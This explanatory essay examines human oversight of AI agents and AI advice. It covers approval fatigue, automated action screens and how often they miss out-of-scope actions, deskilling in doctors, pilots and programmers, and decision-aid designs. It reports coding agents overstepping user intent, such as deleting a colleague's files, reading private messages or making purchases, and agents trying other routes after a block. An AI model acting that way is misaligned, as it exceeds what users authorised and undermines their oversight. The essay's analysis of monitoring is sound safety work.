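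Many users avoid approval requests by automating them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

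That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users also don't step in much more often than beginners, as The Decoder noted in its report on the study.

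Switching off approval requests makes it harder to catch an agent's mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Accident reports can't establish how common accidents are, but these suggest that people give up on requests partly because the requests contain so little information.

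Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents. The developers were reporting their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative. Those who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve riskier actions without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands.

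*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against designing agents that learn to stop asking about whatever a user always approves, because repeated approval may reflect tiredness and not a settled preference. The study is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more.

### How supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that the job of supervising an agent itself makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to guard against the agent's mistakes while doing her own work. The agent produces a long record of plans, commands and results faster than she can read it, and its proposals anchor her judgement. When the agent seldom needs her, she also loses track of the work and gets out of practice, as in Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

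They add that the damage could compound. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce agents that write more fluent, more skimmable plans, and users would then approve those plans with even less thought.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it has not yet been established. Much of their evidence for the wider diagnosis is indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom, research on older kinds of automation, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on is more direct evidence, but it shows a loss of attention within a session and does not establish whether months of supervising agents make people permanently worse at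 it.

Some of the proposed remedies are for developers and others are for employers. Developers can use cognitive forcing, group related actions so that users review them together, and limit what the agent may do without permission. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. They can also plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

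Good evidence, going back to Mackworth, supports breaks and rotation. But several of the other measures take time. If a thoughtful check lasts a minute, 300 of them take five hours. A user has time to check a few actions an hour this way at most, so something has to select those actions.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to assess, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn how they behave. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree in part, but argue that explanations can mislead, that reading them takes more attention from already tired reviewers, and that no interface can replace time off. The third is that developers will eventually train AI so well that nobody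 needs to watch it. They answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on the approvals of exhausted reviewers could instead increase the need for supervision.

All three replies are reasonable, but none answers the argument that software should do most of the watching. Developers have since acted on that argument.

### Letting software screen the actions

One way to compensate for limited human attention is to have people review fewer of an agent's actions. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping and recommends pausing only for high-risk decisions. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and before long a poor one. Hembree (2026), in *Why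 Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes him and adds that Amazon has a commercial reason to want fewer human checkpoints, since it sells the agents. The Next Web reports similar views at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

OpenAI has built such a screen for Codex, its coding agent. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and has to ask before it acts outside. A second AI agent now answers those requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

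| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

At 20 seconds per request, the user spends one minute checking instead of four hours. She also no longer has to search for the rare dangerous request, because she sees only the three that the reviewing agent flagged.

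Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude usually tries another approach. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people had caught 13.6% of them, and it did not get worse as sessions went on.

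In that comparison, adding human review to auto mode would have made little difference. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. If they had checked everything auto mode passed, the total caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Whether the software blocks a risky action or refers it to a person matters a great deal. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the software flags 18 of them along with 40 harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags, it stops 18 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If it instead refers them to a user who refuses two-thirds of the dangerous ones, only 12 dangerous actions are stopped. The user lets the harmless actions through, but her review can only reduce the number of dangerous actions stopped, because she never sees the two that the software missed.

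Yan's experiment suggests that this danger is real. The simulated day included 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Showing people fewer requests did not make them more careful. This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

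This test was not entirely fair to screening, which is mainly meant to reduce fatigue, because nobody gets tired in two minutes. Nor was every approval necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have liked the idea of the lounge. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will think hard about a request just because software chose it for them.

### What the screen misses

The 89% figure comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that users who already check every action carefully may be worse off if they switch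 to auto mode.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this weakness in three products. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets and means only her own files, but doesn't write that down. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too. The products' automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues then put the same actions to the checkers again, with and without a sentence that stated the limits:

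| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have known the rule. Using a stronger AI model did not reliably help. When the researchers stated the limits at the start and reran the whole tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

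The samples were small, and the tasks came from a benchmark full of vague requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. When a request named its target directly, the agents almost never went out of scope. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user has to think of the limits herself. Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, then 10, then 16. This result is small, but it bears on the wider argument for compensating design, in which inconsistency is supposed to be a human failing.

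The misses suggest that people can decide what the agent may access or change, but the screen can't. The user makes this decision once per task, at the start, when she is fresh, instead of 300 times an hour. People also seem to take this stage more seriously, judging by the 39% of plans they reject.

People may be reluctant to commit themselves, though. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, more than either of the other groups. Limits for a single task might be easier to set than rules for a whole category, but Yan did not test that.

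### Who checks the screen

The companies that sell these screens usually also test them. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security. A company can only test for the failures it thinks of. Anthropic's experiment and the one by Yang and colleagues produced very different results for Claude Code, partly because one used obviously dangerous commands and the other used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong files.

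A second AI model could check the first, but it would help only to the extent that its errors were independent of the first model's, and somebody would then have to check the second. People could also audit a random sample of the actions the screen approved. No agent would be waiting for the result, so the auditor could take her time and stop when she was tired. But serious misses are rare, and she would have to check about 3,000 approved actions and find no serious misses to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 1,000. At 20 seconds each, that would take nearly 17 hours, and people are bad at searching for rare targets.

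Planting known dangerous actions takes less work than random checks. Three hundred of them would be enough to measure the screen's catch rate to within about four percentage points, and mixing some into the audit would show whether the auditor was still paying attention. Planted cases can't test for dangers that nobody thought to plant, so an organisation needs some random checks as well. It also needs a record of what its agents did, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

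Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are the systems customers depend on. This is much more manageable. A developer who reviews ten such changes in a day, at ten minutes each, needs 100 minutes, the same time she would have spent on 300 hurried checks of a single hour's work.

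## Loss of skill through reliance on AI

A developer who reviews ten important changes a day protects her company only if she can still tell good code from bad. She may gradually lose that ability if an agent writes all the code, just as Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skill while they watched screens.

The loss can reinforce itself. Suppose a radiologist corrects 60% of the mammogram software's errors, enough for her review to improve its results. The software then takes over most of the reading, and after a few years with less practice she corrects only 40%, which is no longer enough. A trial would now find better results when the software decides alone. That finding would be accurate for her current skill, but her review would still improve the results if the hospital had kept her in practice.

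A trainee who has always had the software may never acquire the skill. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) warns that overreliance may be especially harmful to doctors early in their careers for this reason. Refresher sessions can only restore a skill that someone once had. A failure to learn a skill is also harder to notice than the loss of one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work mostly show people using skills they already have, and little about whether they are forming new ones. If a hospital's senior radiologists trained before AI, it could go unnoticed until they retire that their junior colleagues never learned the skill.

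### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. The best-known evidence that this happens to experienced doctors comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

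Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in Poland during the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). In colonoscopies with AI, the share was 25.3%. Comparing only colonoscopies with and without AI after its introduction would therefore make the software look helpful, even though doctors had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group have already grown used to it. That is possible, but in the Polish data the differences between 25.3% and the other two figures could be due to chance.

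The study can't show that AI caused the drop. Every doctor received the software, so there was no comparison group without it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, which nearly doubled the number of colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but researchers can adjust only for recorded factors, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients.

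One clinic also started with a detection rate of 39.7%, far above the others, and an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell at all four clinics, but without that clinic the overall drop would have been about 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget something. They may have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing things out, and that habit could disappear once the software was gone. Their detection of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

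In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
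| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one, because doctors might be less watchful on AI-free days only while they still use AI on other days. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. For the inexperienced ones, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm.

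A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. Their added experience could again have offset a loss of skill.

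Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right given the later results. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a long period, then have both groups examine comparable patients without AI.

### Programmers learning with AI

The evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

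Those who had the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. On average they were not significantly faster, although all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The difference in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them what they needed for the quiz. Debugging is one of the main skills a person needs to supervise a coding agent.

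Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
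| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged 69%, and the other 12 averaged 33%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able.

The experiment took about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. A programmer who needed it every day might eventually learn it properly, or she might have an agent write the code each time. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less participation.

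### What pilots forget

Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and their hand-flying was mostly sound, even though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to move the controls turned off.

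The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks of flying. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing. They still knew how to operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

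The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem when the altimeter gave a false reading. But five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill had been lost. Skill loss still probably explains the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots had trained thoroughly on the old equipment and none still practised with it. A 1971 study had found the same split among pilots who had not flown for four months. But hand-flying can also suffer from lack of practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 airline pilots in a simulator and found that the amount of practice and training affected how well the pilots flew using basic instruments.

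These results are worrying for any design that relies on a person to take over when the machine fails. Taking over means noticing a fault, working out its cause and deciding what to do, and these are the kinds of skill that fade fastest. Following along as the machine works may help to preserve them. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors, but a correlation among 16 people can't show that inattention had caused them to lose the skill.

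### Skills that can safely lapse

People have given up many skills to earlier tools without much harm. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" and compare AI with calculators and autopilot. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable, faulty or misleading.

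People can safely let a skill lapse if the machine is reliable enough to work unchecked and, when it stops, the work can wait or another machine can do it. A calculator meets both conditions because it is almost never wrong and a broken one is easy to replace, but AI often fails at least one of them.

The person must also not need the skill for the rest of the job. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current colonoscopy software doesn't warn doctors who withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the bowel unexamined. It can mark only what the doctor brings into view, so a doctor who waits for marks instead of searching may miss growths even when the software works perfectly.

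How much a loss of unaided skill matters also depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI was introduced, and now find them in 22% when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If AI adds those points to the original 28%, doctors find adenomas in more patients overall than before if they use it in more than 43% of colonoscopies. But if the unaided doctors in the trials had already lost skill, AI may only raise detection from 22% to 30%, and doctors would have to use it in more than 75% of colonoscopies to improve on the original rate.

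A clinic that always has AI available can focus mainly on how well its doctors perform with it. HMP Global Learning Network reports an American study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% in the period before AI. Other improvements in care could explain some of that difference. If AI explains most of it, giving up the software to protect doctors' unaided skill would do patients more harm than good.

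### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people learn, depending on what it leaves them to do. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths without AI, with a chatbot that could supply answers, or with an AI tutor that guided them through the problem. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group did no worse.

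A school that looked only at the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was helping. The tutor avoided harm, but this does not show that it taught students more than ordinary practice does. There is some evidence of lasting benefits elsewhere. Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI, and Okumura's team suggests in *Reply to Henry and East* that the better Japanese doctors may have carried over skills from working with AI.

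An employer who wants staff to learn may have to give up some of the time AI saves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for the group without AI. Those who used it to understand the code took 22 to 24 minutes, so they saved little or no time. A manager who judges junior programmers by speed will push them towards having AI write everything, which teaches them less.

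### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. With separate audits, the hospital in the mammogram example would see its radiologist's unaided reading getting worse before it used her poor results as a reason to replace her.

Switching the AI off on some days may not be enough to preserve skill. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, 47% of the colonoscopies that Budzyń and colleagues counted took place without it. If AI caused the drop in detection, working without it almost half the time did not prevent the drop. Practice without AI may work better if people find out what they missed, which a doctor rarely does during an ordinary colonoscopy.

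The content of the practice matters too. In Casner's study, pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A hospital could instead test radiologists on old scans with known diagnoses, including cancers the software missed, and vary the kinds of error. This would measure their correction rate without putting patients at risk.

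Trainees need to practise without AI before they rely on it, since Casner's pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly before automation took over. They also need tests without AI, because people with very different skills can produce equally good work with it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, found patterns consistent with AI-free competitions admitting those who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising.

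Nobody has established how much practice a radiologist would need to remain a competent fallback. Half a day a month would take about 2.5% of her working time, and a hospital that expects her to take over when the software fails should include that time in the software's cost. If the hospital won't pay for this practice, it needs another plan for failures, such as postponing routine screening until the software works again.

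## Designs that help people judge AI advice

Practice without AI can preserve a radiologist's ability to read scans by herself, but on most days she will see the software's answer. How she uses it depends partly on how the screen presents it. A designer can require her own reading first, include reasons for the software's answer, show its confidence level, or leave out the recommendation.

Experimenters often call such a design a success if people accept less wrong advice, but this also happens when people become more suspicious of all advice. The condition for review to help also applies to a change of design. A design that raises both the correction rate and the harmful override rate improves accuracy only if the first rises more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as much as the second, where *a* is the machine's accuracy.

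### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or answer the question themselves before seeing them.

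The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last row is an estimate worked out from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Those the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The three kinds of forcing did about equally well. They raised the correction rate by 19 points, more than tripling it, though people without AI still did much better on the same questions. Forcing also seems to have made people reject more correct advice, as the harmful override rate rose by about five points. Because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, this almost cancelled the benefit. The AI alone would have scored 75%, well above any of the groups.

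On these figures, cognitive forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, it would lower accuracy by nearly three percentage points, though this is a rough estimate because people might respond differently to a better AI. Forcing did help people tell good advice from bad, but not enough to avoid this estimated loss. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, it did not help even that much.

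Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking, who also liked the forcing designs less.

People who use language models often have to review a plan and a long draft instead of a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews, with plans and drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Before judging the work, some participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed. Others considered how the result would change if a step were different, and a third group did both.

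The questions about assumptions reduced acceptance of flawed work the most, without making the task more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that asked its staff to choose between the designs would probably pick the wrong one. The company would also need to check that the questions about assumptions did not lead people to reject sound plans.

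### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explaining the AI's answer made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a good reason. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and most explanations don't make checking easier.

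They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and for some participants it also drew its route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers just as often with the drawn route as without it. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, the drawn route made people accept wrong answers less often and raised their accuracy.

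Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but people given them accepted as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. Following the directions was about as much work as solving the maze. When the researchers instead coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried that version. Offering a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also made people accept fewer wrong answers.

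People liked the explanations that helped them, but not the forcing designs. When choosing between more pay and an easier task, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for written directions.

A drawn route can help people correct more wrong answers without making them suspicious of right ones, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Few explanations provide such proof. If the mammogram software highlights the area that led to its score, the radiologist learns where to look, but she still has to decide whether the area is cancer. An explanation like that can just make the advice more persuasive. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

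People can check some language model work with little effort. A lawyer can click from a claim in an AI's summary to the sentence in the contract that supports it. The lawyer will catch an invented clause this way, but won't find one that the summary left out.

### Showing how sure the AI is

One group in Buçinca's experiment saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. Showing uncertainty should help people see when to look harder, but this group did no better than people who saw only the explanation, and liked the system no more or less.

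*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a version for language models. About 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were equally common. For one group, they coloured the words that the model had been unlikely to choose, using red for probabilities below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%.

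On the logic questions, people went from 36% correct to 46% after seeing the advice. They could have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Colouring the uncertain words led people to follow less bad advice, but it did not significantly improve accuracy and mostly did not help them tell good advice from bad. A likely reason is that the colours reflected the model's uncertainty about each word rather than whether the advice was correct. A model may give a word a low probability because several others would fit equally well, and it may give a high probability to every word in a false statement.

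On the logic questions, only a plain reminder to verify the advice significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. The reminder did not significantly raise accuracy, and the researchers doubt that it would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls *evaluative AI*. Most decision aids "recommend and defend", in the words of *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025). An evaluative system presents the evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to choose. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes one for skin cancer. The user picks a possible diagnosis and sees which image features support it and which count against it.

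One way to measure the evidence is by its weight, which compares how often a feature *x* appears when a hypothesis *h* is true with how often it appears otherwise:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 15% of other moles. The ratio is four, so the weight is log 4, or about 1.4 in favour of melanoma. If 30% of melanomas are small, compared with 60% of other moles, the ratio is one half and the weight is about −0.7. If the features are independent, the weights add up to log 2, so a small mole with an irregular border has twice the odds of being a melanoma that it had before the examination. A doctor who knows that one feature is misleading in this patient can ignore its weight and keep the other.

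Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI's prediction was wrong for half the houses.

| | Recommendation and evidence for it | Evidence for it, recommendation hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
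| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Simply hiding the recommendation made people disagree with the AI more, by about as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Showing the evidence on every option made disagreement more selective. It rose by about 21 points when the AI was wrong and by only seven when it was right, and the Brier score improved. But the AI was wrong half the time, which makes the design look better than it would with a more accurate AI. At the same rates of disagreement, showing evidence on every option would produce more right answers than giving a recommendation only if the AI were less than about 76% accurate. The true threshold is lower still, because people who disagreed with a wrong prediction sometimes chose another wrong price.

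Evaluative AI also depends on the same model that would have made the recommendation. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant chose medium.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found no gain in accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and the AI was 70% accurate. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. Le's participants took no longer with evidence on every option, perhaps because those who received a recommendation also had evidence to read.

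Benk and Miller argue that accuracy conceals a difference in how people decided. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence she needs before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real cases she catches, *F* is the share of false alarms, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations, then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

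threshold = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A radiologist who catches 80% of cancers and recalls 10% of healthy women has a sensitivity of 2.1 and a threshold of 0.2. A colleague who catches 90% and recalls 20% has the same sensitivity, so she is equally good at recognising cancer, but her lower threshold of −0.2 means she recalls women more readily.

In the experiment, recommendations lowered people's thresholds, while people shown evidence without a recommendation had about the same thresholds as people without AI. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no more stable. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. That description is fair if the unaided threshold was about right, but a hospital whose radiologists miss too many cancers might want a lower threshold.

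Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) instead tested 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems, using a simulated AI rather than a language model. The clinicians listened to descriptions of badly injured children, each about 90 seconds long, and had until 30 seconds after the description ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others, it also added recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

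Without AI, the clinicians made the right decision about 56% of the time. The summary alone did not significantly improve on that, but the summary with recommendations did, raising accuracy to around 66%. Neither took more time, and the clinicians preferred having both to having no AI. This is weak evidence against leaving out recommendations, because the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

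Most clinicians had already made up their minds when the recommendations appeared, so the recommendations often acted as a kind of cognitive forcing. This limited the harm from bad advice, with clinicians switching to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation only twice. It also limited the benefit, because when the recommendation was right, clinicians corrected a wrong answer 15 times but kept one 51 times.

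### Planted test cases

To check whether baggage screeners are paying attention, airports use software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The software tells the screener afterwards whether she caught it, which is feedback she seldom gets from real bags. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, who studied the results of such tests in 2005, recommended judging a screener only on many tests with a wide variety of pictures.

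A hospital could do the same by mixing old scans into a radiologist's daily work, each with a known diagnosis and wrong advice from the software. If the software is 99% accurate and she reads 100 scans a day, one planted error a day would double the number of errors she meets. After 50 planted errors, the hospital would know how often she corrects them to within about 14 percentage points. It would also have to plant scans with right advice, or she could pass every test by rejecting whatever the software recommended. Two planted scans a day would take about 2% of her reading time. The hospital would have to make sure no patient received a result from a planted scan. Some radiologists might also resent being tested secretly.

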